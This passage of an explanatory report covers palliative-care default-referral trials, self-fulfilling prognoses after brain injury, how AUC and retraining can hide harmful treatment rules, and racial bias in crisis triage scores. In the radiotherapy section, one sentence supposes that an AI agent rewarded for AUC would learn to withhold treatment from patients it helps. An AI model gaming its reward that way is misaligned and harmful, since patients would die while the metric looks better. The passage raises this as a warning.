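In the third trial, the doctors made the prediction themselves. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,500 stays in 17 intensive care units in North Carolina. The patients had a chronic serious illness and had been on a ventilator for at least two days, and 35.7% died in the hospital.

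The trial compared usual care with two prompts in the electronic record, used separately and together. One prompt asked doctors whether they expected the patient to be alive in six months and how well the patient would be functioning then. The other asked whether they had offered treatment focused only on comfort and, if not, why not. Doctors could ignore the prompts but completed them for 75% of patients.

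Neither prompt detectably changed length of stay or deaths in the hospital. With the comfort-care prompt, 10.9% of patients went to hospice, compared with 7.3% in usual care, an adjusted difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 10). Orders for comfort care came earlier, after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. With both prompts, 8.9% went to hospice, and the lower bound of the interval for the adjusted difference was zero.

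These benefits could be due to chance. The researchers examined 22 secondary outcomes for each of three versions of the prompts and highlighted three results. With 66 comparisons, about three would look significant even if the prompts did nothing. In an interview with Smith, *Nudges for prognosis and comfort care in the ICU*, Courtright answers that a prompt about comfort care has an obvious way of leading to hospice and comfort orders. That makes a real effect more likely than if the three results had been scattered among unrelated outcomes, but the trial needs repeating. The health system removed the prompt when the study ended.

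The prognosis prompt alone changed none of the outcomes. As in SUPPORT, getting doctors to consider a patient's prognosis was not enough, although this time they made the forecast themselves. With the comfort-care prompt, doctors were asked about a specific step and had to give a reason for not taking it. If the prompt's effect is real, it suggests that doctors needed a push to offer comfort care more than they needed another estimate.

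### What a doctor's silence shows

Most doctors let the default orders stand, and several accounts of the trials treat this as approval. Raeke (2024), in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, quotes Courtright as saying the results "suggest that the default order strategy was generally acceptable to clinicians." The National Institute on Aging, which funded the hospital trial, also thought doctors probably found the orders acceptable, because they cancelled so few.

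A low cancellation rate shows that few doctors objected strongly enough to act, but the rest may not have read the message or thought the patient needed palliative care. When Smith and Widera, both doctors, discussed the intensive care trial, Widera described a box that appears whenever he opens a patient's chart, and said he clicks "OK" with no idea what it says.

A 90% non-cancellation rate may not mean that doctors agreed 90% of the time. The clearest reason for doubt is the contrast with Penn, where most reminders led to no recorded conversation. In Tennessee, most messages also went unanswered, but those patients got a phone call. Doctors did not have to think differently about palliative care to produce this difference, because busy people often do nothing and the default determines what happens next. When Mayo Clinic's intensive care doctors had to agree actively, they accepted only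 37% of the consultations that a specialist had recommended, although the patients and hospitals were different.

Interviews from the hospital trial show another reason doctors don't object. *I don't have time to sit and talk with them* (2020) reports interviews with 28 hospital doctors about patients with dementia, the group for whom doctors cancelled the fewest orders. According to PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, a summary by the Penn center that ran the trial, lack of time was a strong reason to accept a consultation, and some doctors also lacked confidence in their own palliative care skills. A doctor may therefore let an order stand because the patient needs a long conversation and someone else has offered to have it. This may be good for the patient, but it doesn't mean the doctor has judged that the patient needs a specialist.

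Clinicians in Tennessee may also have found it more comfortable to stay silent than to object. The message said that the practice was "committed to offering palliative care", and it carried the names of the practice's president and chief medical officer. A clinician who opted out had to explain why to the people in charge. Asking for reasons discourages careless refusals, but it can also discourage justified ones.

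Halpern considers a default fair if cancelling an order takes no more effort than placing one. If the hospital hides the default and cancelling takes 27 clicks, he calls that "sludge", his word for obstacles that make one choice needlessly hard. By this standard, both defaults were fair to a doctor who read the alert, though easy cancelling did not help a doctor who missed it.

Newer trials may show more clearly what doctors think. In Palliative Connect, listed in Tundra Space's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge for Generalist or Specialist*, doctors choose between providing palliative care themselves, calling a specialist and deferring the decision. Unlike the three completed trials, Palliative Connect uses a machine learning model to find patients, with a threshold of 40% risk of death within six months. A study in nine MedStar hospitals, listed on the trial site Syfrah, compares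 alerts that need a doctor's order with alerts that lead to a consultation unless the doctor opts out. Another trial, by Halpern and Courtright's group, combines a default with a mortality prediction. In one arm, a patient with at least a 70% risk of dying within a year gets a specialist consultation unless a clinician cancels it, according to Veeva's *Comparing Optimized Models of Primary and Specialist Services for Palliative Care*.

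### What patients were told

The Tennessee nurse used a script to introduce palliative care as a way to improve the patient's quality of life. The nurse explained that it could continue alongside cancer treatment and was different from hospice. This description is accurate, and it may have reassured people who would have taken "palliative care" to mean that they were about to die.

The script also suggested a reply for patients who asked whether the doctor had said something was wrong. The nurse could say that the service was available to all the practice's cancer patients, and that she or he was offering it because of factors such as recent hospital visits, symptoms, distress or other illnesses. The reply did not mention that a program had added up a score, and it left out age, which earned some patients a point. It also did not answer the question about the doctor, when in most cases the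 truthful answer would have been that the doctor had received a message two days earlier and not objected.

Some patients first heard of palliative care from the call offering it. One declined because the oncologist had not discussed it and the patient wanted to talk with the oncologist first. Five clinicians had stopped referrals so they could have that conversation before the call. A default speeds up referrals partly by removing that conversation, which a patient may need to know whether the offer signals bad news.

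Review boards waived patients' consent to be in the trial on the grounds that the study evaluated a health system initiative and posed minimal risk. Manz and colleagues gave the same grounds for the waiver in Penn's first trial. Tennessee patients gave consent only if they took part in the quality-of-life surveys. Patients could decline a palliative care visit, but nobody asked whether they wanted to be in a study or have a program score them.

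There is a good case for the waiver. Doctors refer patients to specialists every day without asking permission, and a patient who doesn't want the visit can say no. Halpern also argues that a trial limited to people who consent leaves out many of the patients the system would affect in practice. Patients who agree to a study often differ from those who are too ill, busy or suspicious to sign a form.

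However, "minimal risk" fits the phone call better than everything that may follow it. The trials measured success partly by whether patients had less chemotherapy near death or entered hospice sooner. If a default can change such decisions, patients have some reason to want to know why they were on the list. Without asking for written consent, the nurse could have told them that a computer program looks for patients who might benefit, that it can be wrong, and that their doctor had a chance to object.

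The right to say no also protects patients less than it seems to, because defaults influence patients too. Halpern described two randomized trials to Smith and Widera in which patients completed advance directives with one option already selected. Many more patients chose comfort-focused care when it was the preselected option, and very few changed their answers after learning about the preselection. Halpern thinks this happens because people often have no settled preference about such choices. The Tennessee nurse asked an open question, which left patients freer to decide. A clinical agent that booked the visit and told the patient how to cancel would probably lead to more visits than the nurse did, but a patient's silence would then be as hard to interpret as the doctor's.

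## Withdrawal of life support after brain injury: predictions that help cause deaths

After a severe brain injury, a mistaken prediction can lead doctors and families to turn off a ventilator. The patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct even if the patient would otherwise have recovered. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning that it changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. When a mistaken prediction leads to a default referral instead, the patient gets a phone call or a consultation and can refuse it.

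*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, whose heart stops at 62. Doctors restart it, but he stays in a coma. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so the doctors and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision. Yet if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, so the doctors cannot learn from the mistake.

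According to *Burying our mistakes* (2020), as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Most of the evidence on such decisions concerns doctors' judgments and simple scores, not machine learning, but a model trained on these patients' records would learn from the deaths that followed those decisions.

### Who might have recovered after cardiac arrest

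*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients at one US center who were unresponsive after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. The researchers considered the natural outcome uncertain for 1,431 of them. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted their outcomes as uncertain because doctors may have withheld some treatments.

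A panel of 38 experts reviewed the cases in groups of three or four. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
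| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The article's main result, 63.8%, depends on the most optimistic expert in each group and on a very low threshold. If all 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, continuing treatment would have saved about nine. The median estimate was below 1%.

The estimates may also be too high or too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where doctors often withdraw treatment and never learn what would have happened. They did well on a test with 30 patients who had recovered, giving each a chance of recovery above 25%, but those were probably the easier cases. Without the experts' judgment, the records only show that the share of patients who could have had a good outcome was between 26%, the share who did, and 86%, the share if all the patients with an uncertain prognosis could have recovered.

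Better evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, started with 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had withdrawn life support from these patients for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest. The researchers matched them with patients in South Korea and Italy whose doctors had continued treatment. The matching covered characteristics such as age, the cause of the arrest and how long the heart had stopped. It also covered the number of signs of a poor prognosis, such as pupils that do not react to light or a severely abnormal recording of brain activity. A good recovery meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

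| Good recovery at six months | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment continued |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more poor signs, Korean matches | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 |
| Two or more poor signs, Italian matches | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 |
| All patients, Korean matches | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| All patients, Italian matches | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

For patients with two or more poor signs, withdrawal probably prevented few or no good recoveries. None of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with that many signs, matched or unmatched, recovered well, so the true rate of good recovery is probably below 1%. However, doctors there may have treated such patients less intensively in other ways. Withdrawal did prevent survival with severe disability, which was the outcome for 15% of the matched Korean patients and 25% of the matched Italian patients. Whether that is worse than dying depends on the patient's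 values, so a neurological test cannot determine it.

Patients with fewer than two signs are the worrying group. Lagebrant and colleagues give 18% to 26% as the rate of good recovery for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but these percentages include patients with two or more signs, none of whom recovered well. Without those patients, the rate was about 37% among the Korean matches and 46% among the Italian ones.

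These figures probably overstate the harm, because doctors at the bedside may have seen reasons for pessimism that the researchers could not match on. When the researchers compared all eligible patients, whether or not their doctors had withdrawn treatment, the matched groups had similar rates of good recovery, 31% to 32%. That is somewhat reassuring, but an overall comparison could easily miss a serious problem. The researchers estimated that up to 88 of the patients whose treatment stopped might otherwise have recovered well, which is only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials.

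### How long guidelines advise waiting

The American Heart Association's *Part 11*, its 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest, recommends combining several kinds of test and never relying on a single finding. It advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature has returned to normal and sedation has stopped before drawing conclusions. For cooled patients, the wait is usually at least five days after the heart restarts. These patients may clear sedatives slowly, and sedation can make a brain injury look worse than it is. The guideline also warns that self-fulfilling predictions affect many of the studies behind the tests.

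Resuscitation Council UK, which follows the 2025 European guidelines, considers a poor outcome likely only if an unconscious patient has at least two unfavourable signs 72 hours or more after the heart restarts. It also advises doctors to discuss the prognosis separately from the decision to withdraw treatment, and to take account of other illnesses and the patient's preferences in that decision.

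The results from Korea and Italy support the two-sign rule. However, 39% of the withdrawals that Lagebrant and colleagues studied did not meet it, although the trials had their own rules and required doctors to wait. Tests can remain inconclusive even after waiting, and the American guideline then treats further observation and repeated testing as an option.

### Brain hemorrhage

Doctors often rate the severity of a brain bleed with the ICH score, which runs from 0 to 6. The score adds points for a deeper coma, a large volume of blood, bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled spaces, bleeding low in the brain and an age of 80 or more. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Massad, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12,000 patients in a Florida stroke registry.

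| ICH score | Patients | Treatment withdrawn | Withdrawn within 48 hours | Died in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,630 | 12.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 3–4 | 3,214 | 58.3% | 24.2% | 39.1% |
| 5–6 | 581 | 72.8% | 50.8% | 66.3% |

Of the patients who died in the hospital, 73% had a recorded decision to withdraw treatment. The ICH score would predict death well in these records, but partly because it predicts doctors' decisions. The table cannot show how much of the score's accuracy comes from those decisions, because a severe hemorrhage raises the score and also makes death more likely under any treatment. The region of Florida where the patient was treated also helped predict withdrawal, which suggests that local practice matters as well as the injury.

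A 2015 study by Morgenstern and colleagues examined patients who received full treatment for at least five days. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, 20.2% of the 109 patients died within 30 days, about 30 percentage points fewer than the ICH score predicted. Selection probably explains some of that gap. Of the 417 patients the researchers considered, 148 had a do-not-resuscitate order before the fifth day, and the families and doctors of those who remained may have seen more hope.

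In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (2001), Becker, Baxter and Cohen concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome after a brain hemorrhage, and that some patients in "poor outcome" categories could do reasonably well with aggressive treatment.

*Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pattern at an English hospital. Survival improved markedly after the hospital introduced a package of early treatments, and a fall in do-not-resuscitate orders during the first 24 hours seemed to explain much of the improvement. Such an order should affect care only if the patient's heart or breathing stops, so the researchers looked for signs that it was also limiting other care. The 2016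 review *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* recommends aggressive early treatment and advises against limiting treatment solely because of a prognostic model.

### How a harmful rule can raise the AUC

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients without becoming less accurate. They call a model harmful if using it makes outcomes worse for some group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. A model can meet both definitions, so a hospital may not detect the harm by monitoring accuracy.

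In their example, a hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients with advanced cancer who are likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

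Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones. Six months later, 60 of those with slow tumors and 40 of those with fast tumors are alive. The treatment doesn't affect survival for patients with slow tumors, but only 20 of those with fast tumors would have survived without it. The model correctly predicts 60% survival for patients with slow tumors and 40% for those with fast ones. The hospital then starts treating only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

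| Survived six months | Everyone treated | Only slow tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher prediction and the share of deaths with the lower one. Before the rule, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumors and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC is (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60. Under the rule, 60 of 80 survivors had slow tumors and 80 of 120 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71.

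The rule causes 20 additional deaths, and the model now seems better at predicting who will survive. Treating only the fast-growing tumors would have used the same amount of radiotherapy and kept all 100 survivors alive.

The proof covers a simple case in which patients fall into two groups and doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced. Real practice is more complicated, but the result does not depend on extreme numbers. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful rules sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, including in some cases where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

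### What calibration shows, and how retraining hides it

Checking calibration would reveal the change at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumors but only 20% of those patients now survive. The hospital might attribute this to drift and retrain the model on recent patients. The new model would predict 60% survival for slow tumors and 20% for fast ones. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.71, so it would look better than the old model on both measures.

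The rule would still deny radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, and the reason for denying it would seem stronger. Because none of these patients would receive radiotherapy, the hospital's new data would contain no evidence that it works for them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a similar invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Fewer of these patients survive because they no longer receive it, and the hospital will not notice if the technology later improves enough to help them.

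Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite two lines of mathematical work on repeated retraining. Perdomo and colleagues studied when a model's accuracy settles over successive rounds of use and updating. The other line includes *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, by Liley and colleagues (2021). Predictions that have settled can still do harm. The radiotherapy model would settle after one round of retraining, with 20 of every 200 patients dying who could have lived.

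An AI agent that chose treatments could make this worse. If its developers rewarded it for its AUC, it would score 0.71 by withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumors and 0.60 by giving it. Training would unintentionally favor the choice that causes more deaths. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a related concern about systems that judge whether treatment is futile and then learn from the outcomes of their own decisions.

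### When successful treatment makes a model look wrong

The opposite loop is a self-defeating prediction, in which a warning leads doctors to prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose a model gives 100 surgical patients a 40% risk of a serious complication and another 100 a 10% risk, and both figures are right. Doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, so 20 of them have the complication instead of 40. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups now differ less. Calibration also looks worse, because only 20% of the high-risk group had the complication, not the predicted 40%. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might abandon it, even though doctors had prevented 20 complications by acting on its predictions.

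Retraining would not help here either. The new model would predict a 20% risk for these patients. If doctors gave the drug only when the predicted risk was above 30%, nobody would get it, and 40 patients would have the complication again. The next retrained model would predict a 40% risk, and doctors would start giving the drug again. The hospital would alternate between good and bad care for as long as the model did not account for the treatment.

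A change in AUC can therefore mean opposite things. In the simple situation that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze, its meaning depends on whom the new rule treats and what doctors did before:

| New rule | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with the best prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
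| Treat patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and stays so after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Doctors either treat every group as they did before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to the outcome. Steady calibration would therefore be a sign of failure for a model that is supposed to improve survival by guiding treatment.

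### Treatment hidden in past data

A model can be misleading before anyone uses it, because past treatment has already shaped the records it learns from. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia. Its developers hoped to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because doctors had often given such patients effective intensive care in the hospital, which had kept many of them alive.

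The model was right about past patients, so testing it on other patients from the same period would not have exposed the problem. But if doctors had sent patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk, they would have withheld the treatment that made the risk low. More of these patients would probably have died than the model predicted. Unlike a mistaken prognosis after brain injury, this error would have become visible, but only after patients had been harmed.

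van Geloven and colleagues call such predictions risks "under current care". They tell a doctor what happened to similar patients under the decisions that doctors used to make, which is a different matter from what would happen if this patient's treatment changed. The same problem can make a prediction too gloomy. If oncologists at a clinic usually stopped treating frail patients early, a model trained there would give frail patients a high risk of death, partly because of those decisions. Another oncologist who used that risk as a reason to stop treatment would be repeating the old practice, though the number would look like independent evidence for it.

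### How far this applies to palliative referral

Palliative referral adds care without ending treatment, so it is much less likely than withdrawal of life support to cause the predicted death. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest that using predictions for care planning and psychological support avoids the problem, because neither involves choosing a treatment that changes the predicted risk. For a palliative program, steady calibration may even be a good sign, since the program does not aim to change when patients die.

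The separation is not complete, though, because the Penn and Tennessee programs may also have reduced chemotherapy near death. If an oncologist stopped an effective drug because of a flag, the patient's death would seem to confirm the flag. A conversation could also prolong a patient's life by sparing them a toxic treatment.

Trials have not found that referral shortens lives, but most were not designed to detect a difference in survival. A trial would need roughly 8,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point change in a death rate of about 32%, and the Tennessee trial, which found no detectable difference in survival, had fewer than 300. The trial of default consultations in 11 hospitals was large enough to detect quite small differences, but it counted only deaths in the hospital, so it would have missed a patient who left for hospice and died at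 home a week later.

Mayo Clinic's Control Tower has a more obvious feedback loop, because it predicts palliative care consultations and its list causes some of them. If Mayo retrained the model on patients seen since the program began, the model would learn partly from consultations that its own high rankings had caused. Its AUC could rise even if the specialists were not reaching patients with greater need. The specialists' screening would only partly correct this, because they do not screen patients the model ranks low.

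### Predicting what a treatment would do

van Geloven and colleagues recommend that a model meant to guide treatment should predict the outcome under each option. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would give a patient with a fast tumor a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it. For a slow tumor, both figures would be 60%. A doctor could see at once who benefits.

Such a model is hard to build. The hospital in the example had treated everyone, so its records could not show what happens to untreated patients. Even when records include both treated and untreated patients, adding treatment to the model's inputs is not enough. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For one woman, it predicts an 11% risk over five years if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. Doctors tend to prescribe the medication to people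 with a history of high blood pressure. The model did not include that history, which probably explains the difference, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop the medication.

Developers often lack data on one of the options. In a review that van Geloven and colleagues cite, all 58 studies of models for ECMO included only patients who had received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Randomized trials of the treatment avoid this problem because patients are assigned to treatment at random. But they are often too small for detailed predictions and leave out many of the patients doctors see in practice.

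### Held-out groups and randomized trials

A hospital can also hold out a random group of patients, giving them usual care without showing their doctors the score, and use their outcomes to check and retrain the model. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of the held-out patients with fast tumors would survive, compared with 20% of the other patients with fast tumors. Reliably detecting even this large a difference would take about 80 such patients in each group. If the rule turned out to be good, the held-out patients would have missed its benefits.

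Randomly assigning patients with brain injuries to have life support continued or withdrawn would raise ethical problems. The patients in South Korea and Italy are the nearest substitute for such a trial, since their doctors continued treatment because of law or custom, largely regardless of each patient's prognosis.

Statistical corrections are less useful when every outcome in a group is affected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This could work if some doctors had treated patients despite the prediction. Under a strict radiotherapy rule, however, no recent patient with a fast tumor would have received treatment, and the hospital would have to rely on increasingly old records. Excluding everyone who died after withdrawal has a different drawback. Elmer and colleagues point out that the remaining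 patients are no longer representative, and that nobody at the bedside yet knows which patients will belong to that group.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Some doctors or clinics, chosen at random, get the predictions and others do not, and the researchers compare what happens to all their patients. The comparison does not depend on the model's accuracy, so a self-fulfilling prediction cannot make a harmful program look good. Penn, Duke and Tennessee Oncology ran trials of this general kind, but their main outcomes were conversations, notes and visits. To rule out self-fulfilling harm, a trial would have to follow survival in many more patients and record which treatments their doctors stopped, and whether the patients had wanted them to.

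## Race, insurance and crisis triage: who gains and who loses

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US states prepared for ventilator shortages. By May 2020, according to *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, 26 states had published detailed plans for deciding who would get a ventilator. Such plans, called crisis standards of care, rank patients by chance of survival instead of treating them first come, first served. A patient with a high predicted risk of death would get low priority for a ventilator, whereas at Stanford or Penn the same prediction would lead clinicians to offer a conversation. If a score overestimated the risk of death in one racial group, that group would get more offers of palliative care but fewer ventilators.

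### Plans that hospitals apparently never used

Most of the plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a simple score that does not use machine learning. It gives 0 to 4 points for failure in each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and consciousness), for a total of 0 to 24. In Pennsylvania's plan, patients with fewer than 6 points had the highest priority for intensive care and those with 12 or more had the lowest. As of 2026, almost all crisis plans still use SOFA, according to *Simulating crisis triage*.

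Hospitals do not seem to have ranked any patients for ventilators in this way. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review by the US health department's emergency preparedness service, found that nine state governments declared crisis standards but none systematically required triage of critical care. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* found that only two states, Arizona and New Mexico, formally allowed hospitals to triage ventilators, and apparently no hospital did. In an interview with The Colorado Sun (2021), an expert said hospital administrators in both states denied ever reaching that point. All estimates of who would have lost a ventilator therefore come from simulations using past patients' records.

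Care was also rationed without a formula. Doctors in some overwhelmed areas had to make triage decisions although their state had made no crisis declaration, and some hospitals refused transfers because of patients' insurance. *Hospital Strain During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined 5.9 million hospital patients with sepsis. During COVID-19 surges, rates of death and serious complications were 21% higher among Black patients than among White patients, 44% higher among Asian patients and 45% higher among Hispanic patients. The study cannot show that rationing caused these differences, which were smaller after the first months of the pandemic. Still, comparing a biased score with perfectly fair treatment would be unrealistic, because hospitals without a score did not treat patients perfectly fairly either.

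### How overpredicting deaths lowers a group's priority

Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, used the records of 166,751 US intensive care patients. For APACHE IVa and OASIS, two scores that give a probability of death, they divided the number of actual deaths by the number predicted. A ratio below 1 means the score predicted too many deaths.

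| Observed deaths / predicted deaths | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, which would not have changed anyone's place in the queue if the error had been the same for everybody. But APACHE IVa overestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients. If the ratios in the table hold at every level of risk, a Black patient with a predicted risk of 25% has a real risk of about 17%, and a White patient with a predicted risk of 24% has a real risk of about 18%. A ranking by the score would give the White patient the ventilator because that patient's predicted risk is lower. The same would happen with any White patient whose predicted risk was between about 22% and 25%.

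Comparing AUCs would not have revealed this problem. APACHE IVa ranked patients about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients.

SOFA scores are not probabilities, so *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared death rates among patients with similar scores. The data covered 111,885 intensive care stays in 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The death rates for scores of 6 to 7 and for a score of 8 can be calculated from the paper's published counts for two different state plans.

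| SOFA score | Black patients who died | White patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 6–7 | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| 9–11 | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 12 or more | 47.7% | 50.1% |

Black patients died less often than White patients with similar scores, except at scores of 9 to 11, where the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing patients within the same hospital made the gap in the top score group somewhat larger.

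Miller and colleagues estimated that in a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's thresholds would have wrongly denied top priority in 2,601 stays by Black patients, or 15.6% of the total. They got this number by raising the cutoff for Black patients until the patients eligible for treatment had the same adjusted death rate in both groups. The cutoff had to rise by two points, so the 2,601 stays are those with scores of 6 or 7.

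That estimate probably overstates the harm. A loss is unfair if a Black patient gives up a ventilator to somebody less likely to survive. Of the Black patients with 6 or 7 points, 9.4% died, far more than the 3.8% of White patients in the top group. Among White patients, the death rate rose from 11.1% at 6 to 7 points to 16.6% at 8. The racial gap of 1.7 percentage points in this range therefore equals about half a SOFA point, not two. Correcting for it would still change the outcome for some patients close to the cutoff.

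*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) found errors in the same direction among 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure, with SOFA overestimating deaths among Black patients and underestimating them among White patients. In a simulation the team calls "rudimentary", triage by SOFA would have wrongly kept 9% of all Black patients out of the top category, according to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*. SOFA also predicted deaths poorly across all patients in the study, with an AUC of 0.68.

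Creatinine, which SOFA uses to measure kidney failure, may explain part of the racial difference in calibration. SOFA counts a high blood level as a sign of acute illness, but it can be normal for someone with chronic kidney disease. About 20% of the Black patients in Miller's data had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of the White patients. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from SOFA, the racial difference in calibration became smaller. Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, and SOFA ignores age, but the difference in Miller's study remained after adjustment for age, diagnosis and other illnesses. It also remained among patients with no limits on their treatment, so decisions to withhold care cannot explain all of it.

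### When an accurate score still ranks a group lower

A score can be equally accurate for two groups and still give one of them lower priority because its members are sicker. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, studied six Boston-area hospitals that scored their intensive care patients in spring 2020 in case ventilators ran out, which never happened. The Massachusetts system at first combined SOFA with points for other serious illnesses. After advocates objected to those points, the state replaced them during the surge with doctors' estimates of life expectancy.

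Of 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2%) fell into the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). The AUC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for White patients, and the researchers detected no miscalibration in either group, though they could easily have missed some in a sample this small. Black patients in these units were more than twice as likely as White patients to have COVID-19, and correcting the predictions would not remove a difference that comes from who falls ill.

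The difference was barely statistically significant (P = .046), and *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no association between race and priority among 1,127 patients in two other hospitals. But equal priority does not prove that a score is fair. In Miller's study, Black and White patients had nearly the same distribution of SOFA scores, although Black patients were usually more likely to survive than White patients with the same score.

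Some ethicists have proposed a lottery as an alternative. Riviello and colleagues simulated one for the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone without a ventilator would die. When there were 30 too few ventilators, the score led to 8 additional deaths and the lottery to 23. When there were 140 too few, the score led to 76 and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery did not consistently reduce deaths in any racial group.

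*Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied the guideline to 674 patients from the spring 2020 surge and found that it would not have worsened existing disparities. But 44.4% of the patients who lost their chance of a ventilator would have survived with one, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator. An audit that looked only at differences between groups would have missed that the guideline might increase deaths overall.

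### The choice of what to predict

Bias can also come from the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict. In the best-known case, health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm's label was the cost of care, a proxy for illness. Less money went to the care of Black patients than to that of equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

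Suppose two people have equally bad heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every month, and the other cannot take time off work to see one. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost could predict both bills correctly and still rank the second person as less in need of help. More data or a better model would improve its cost predictions but would not correct this ranking.

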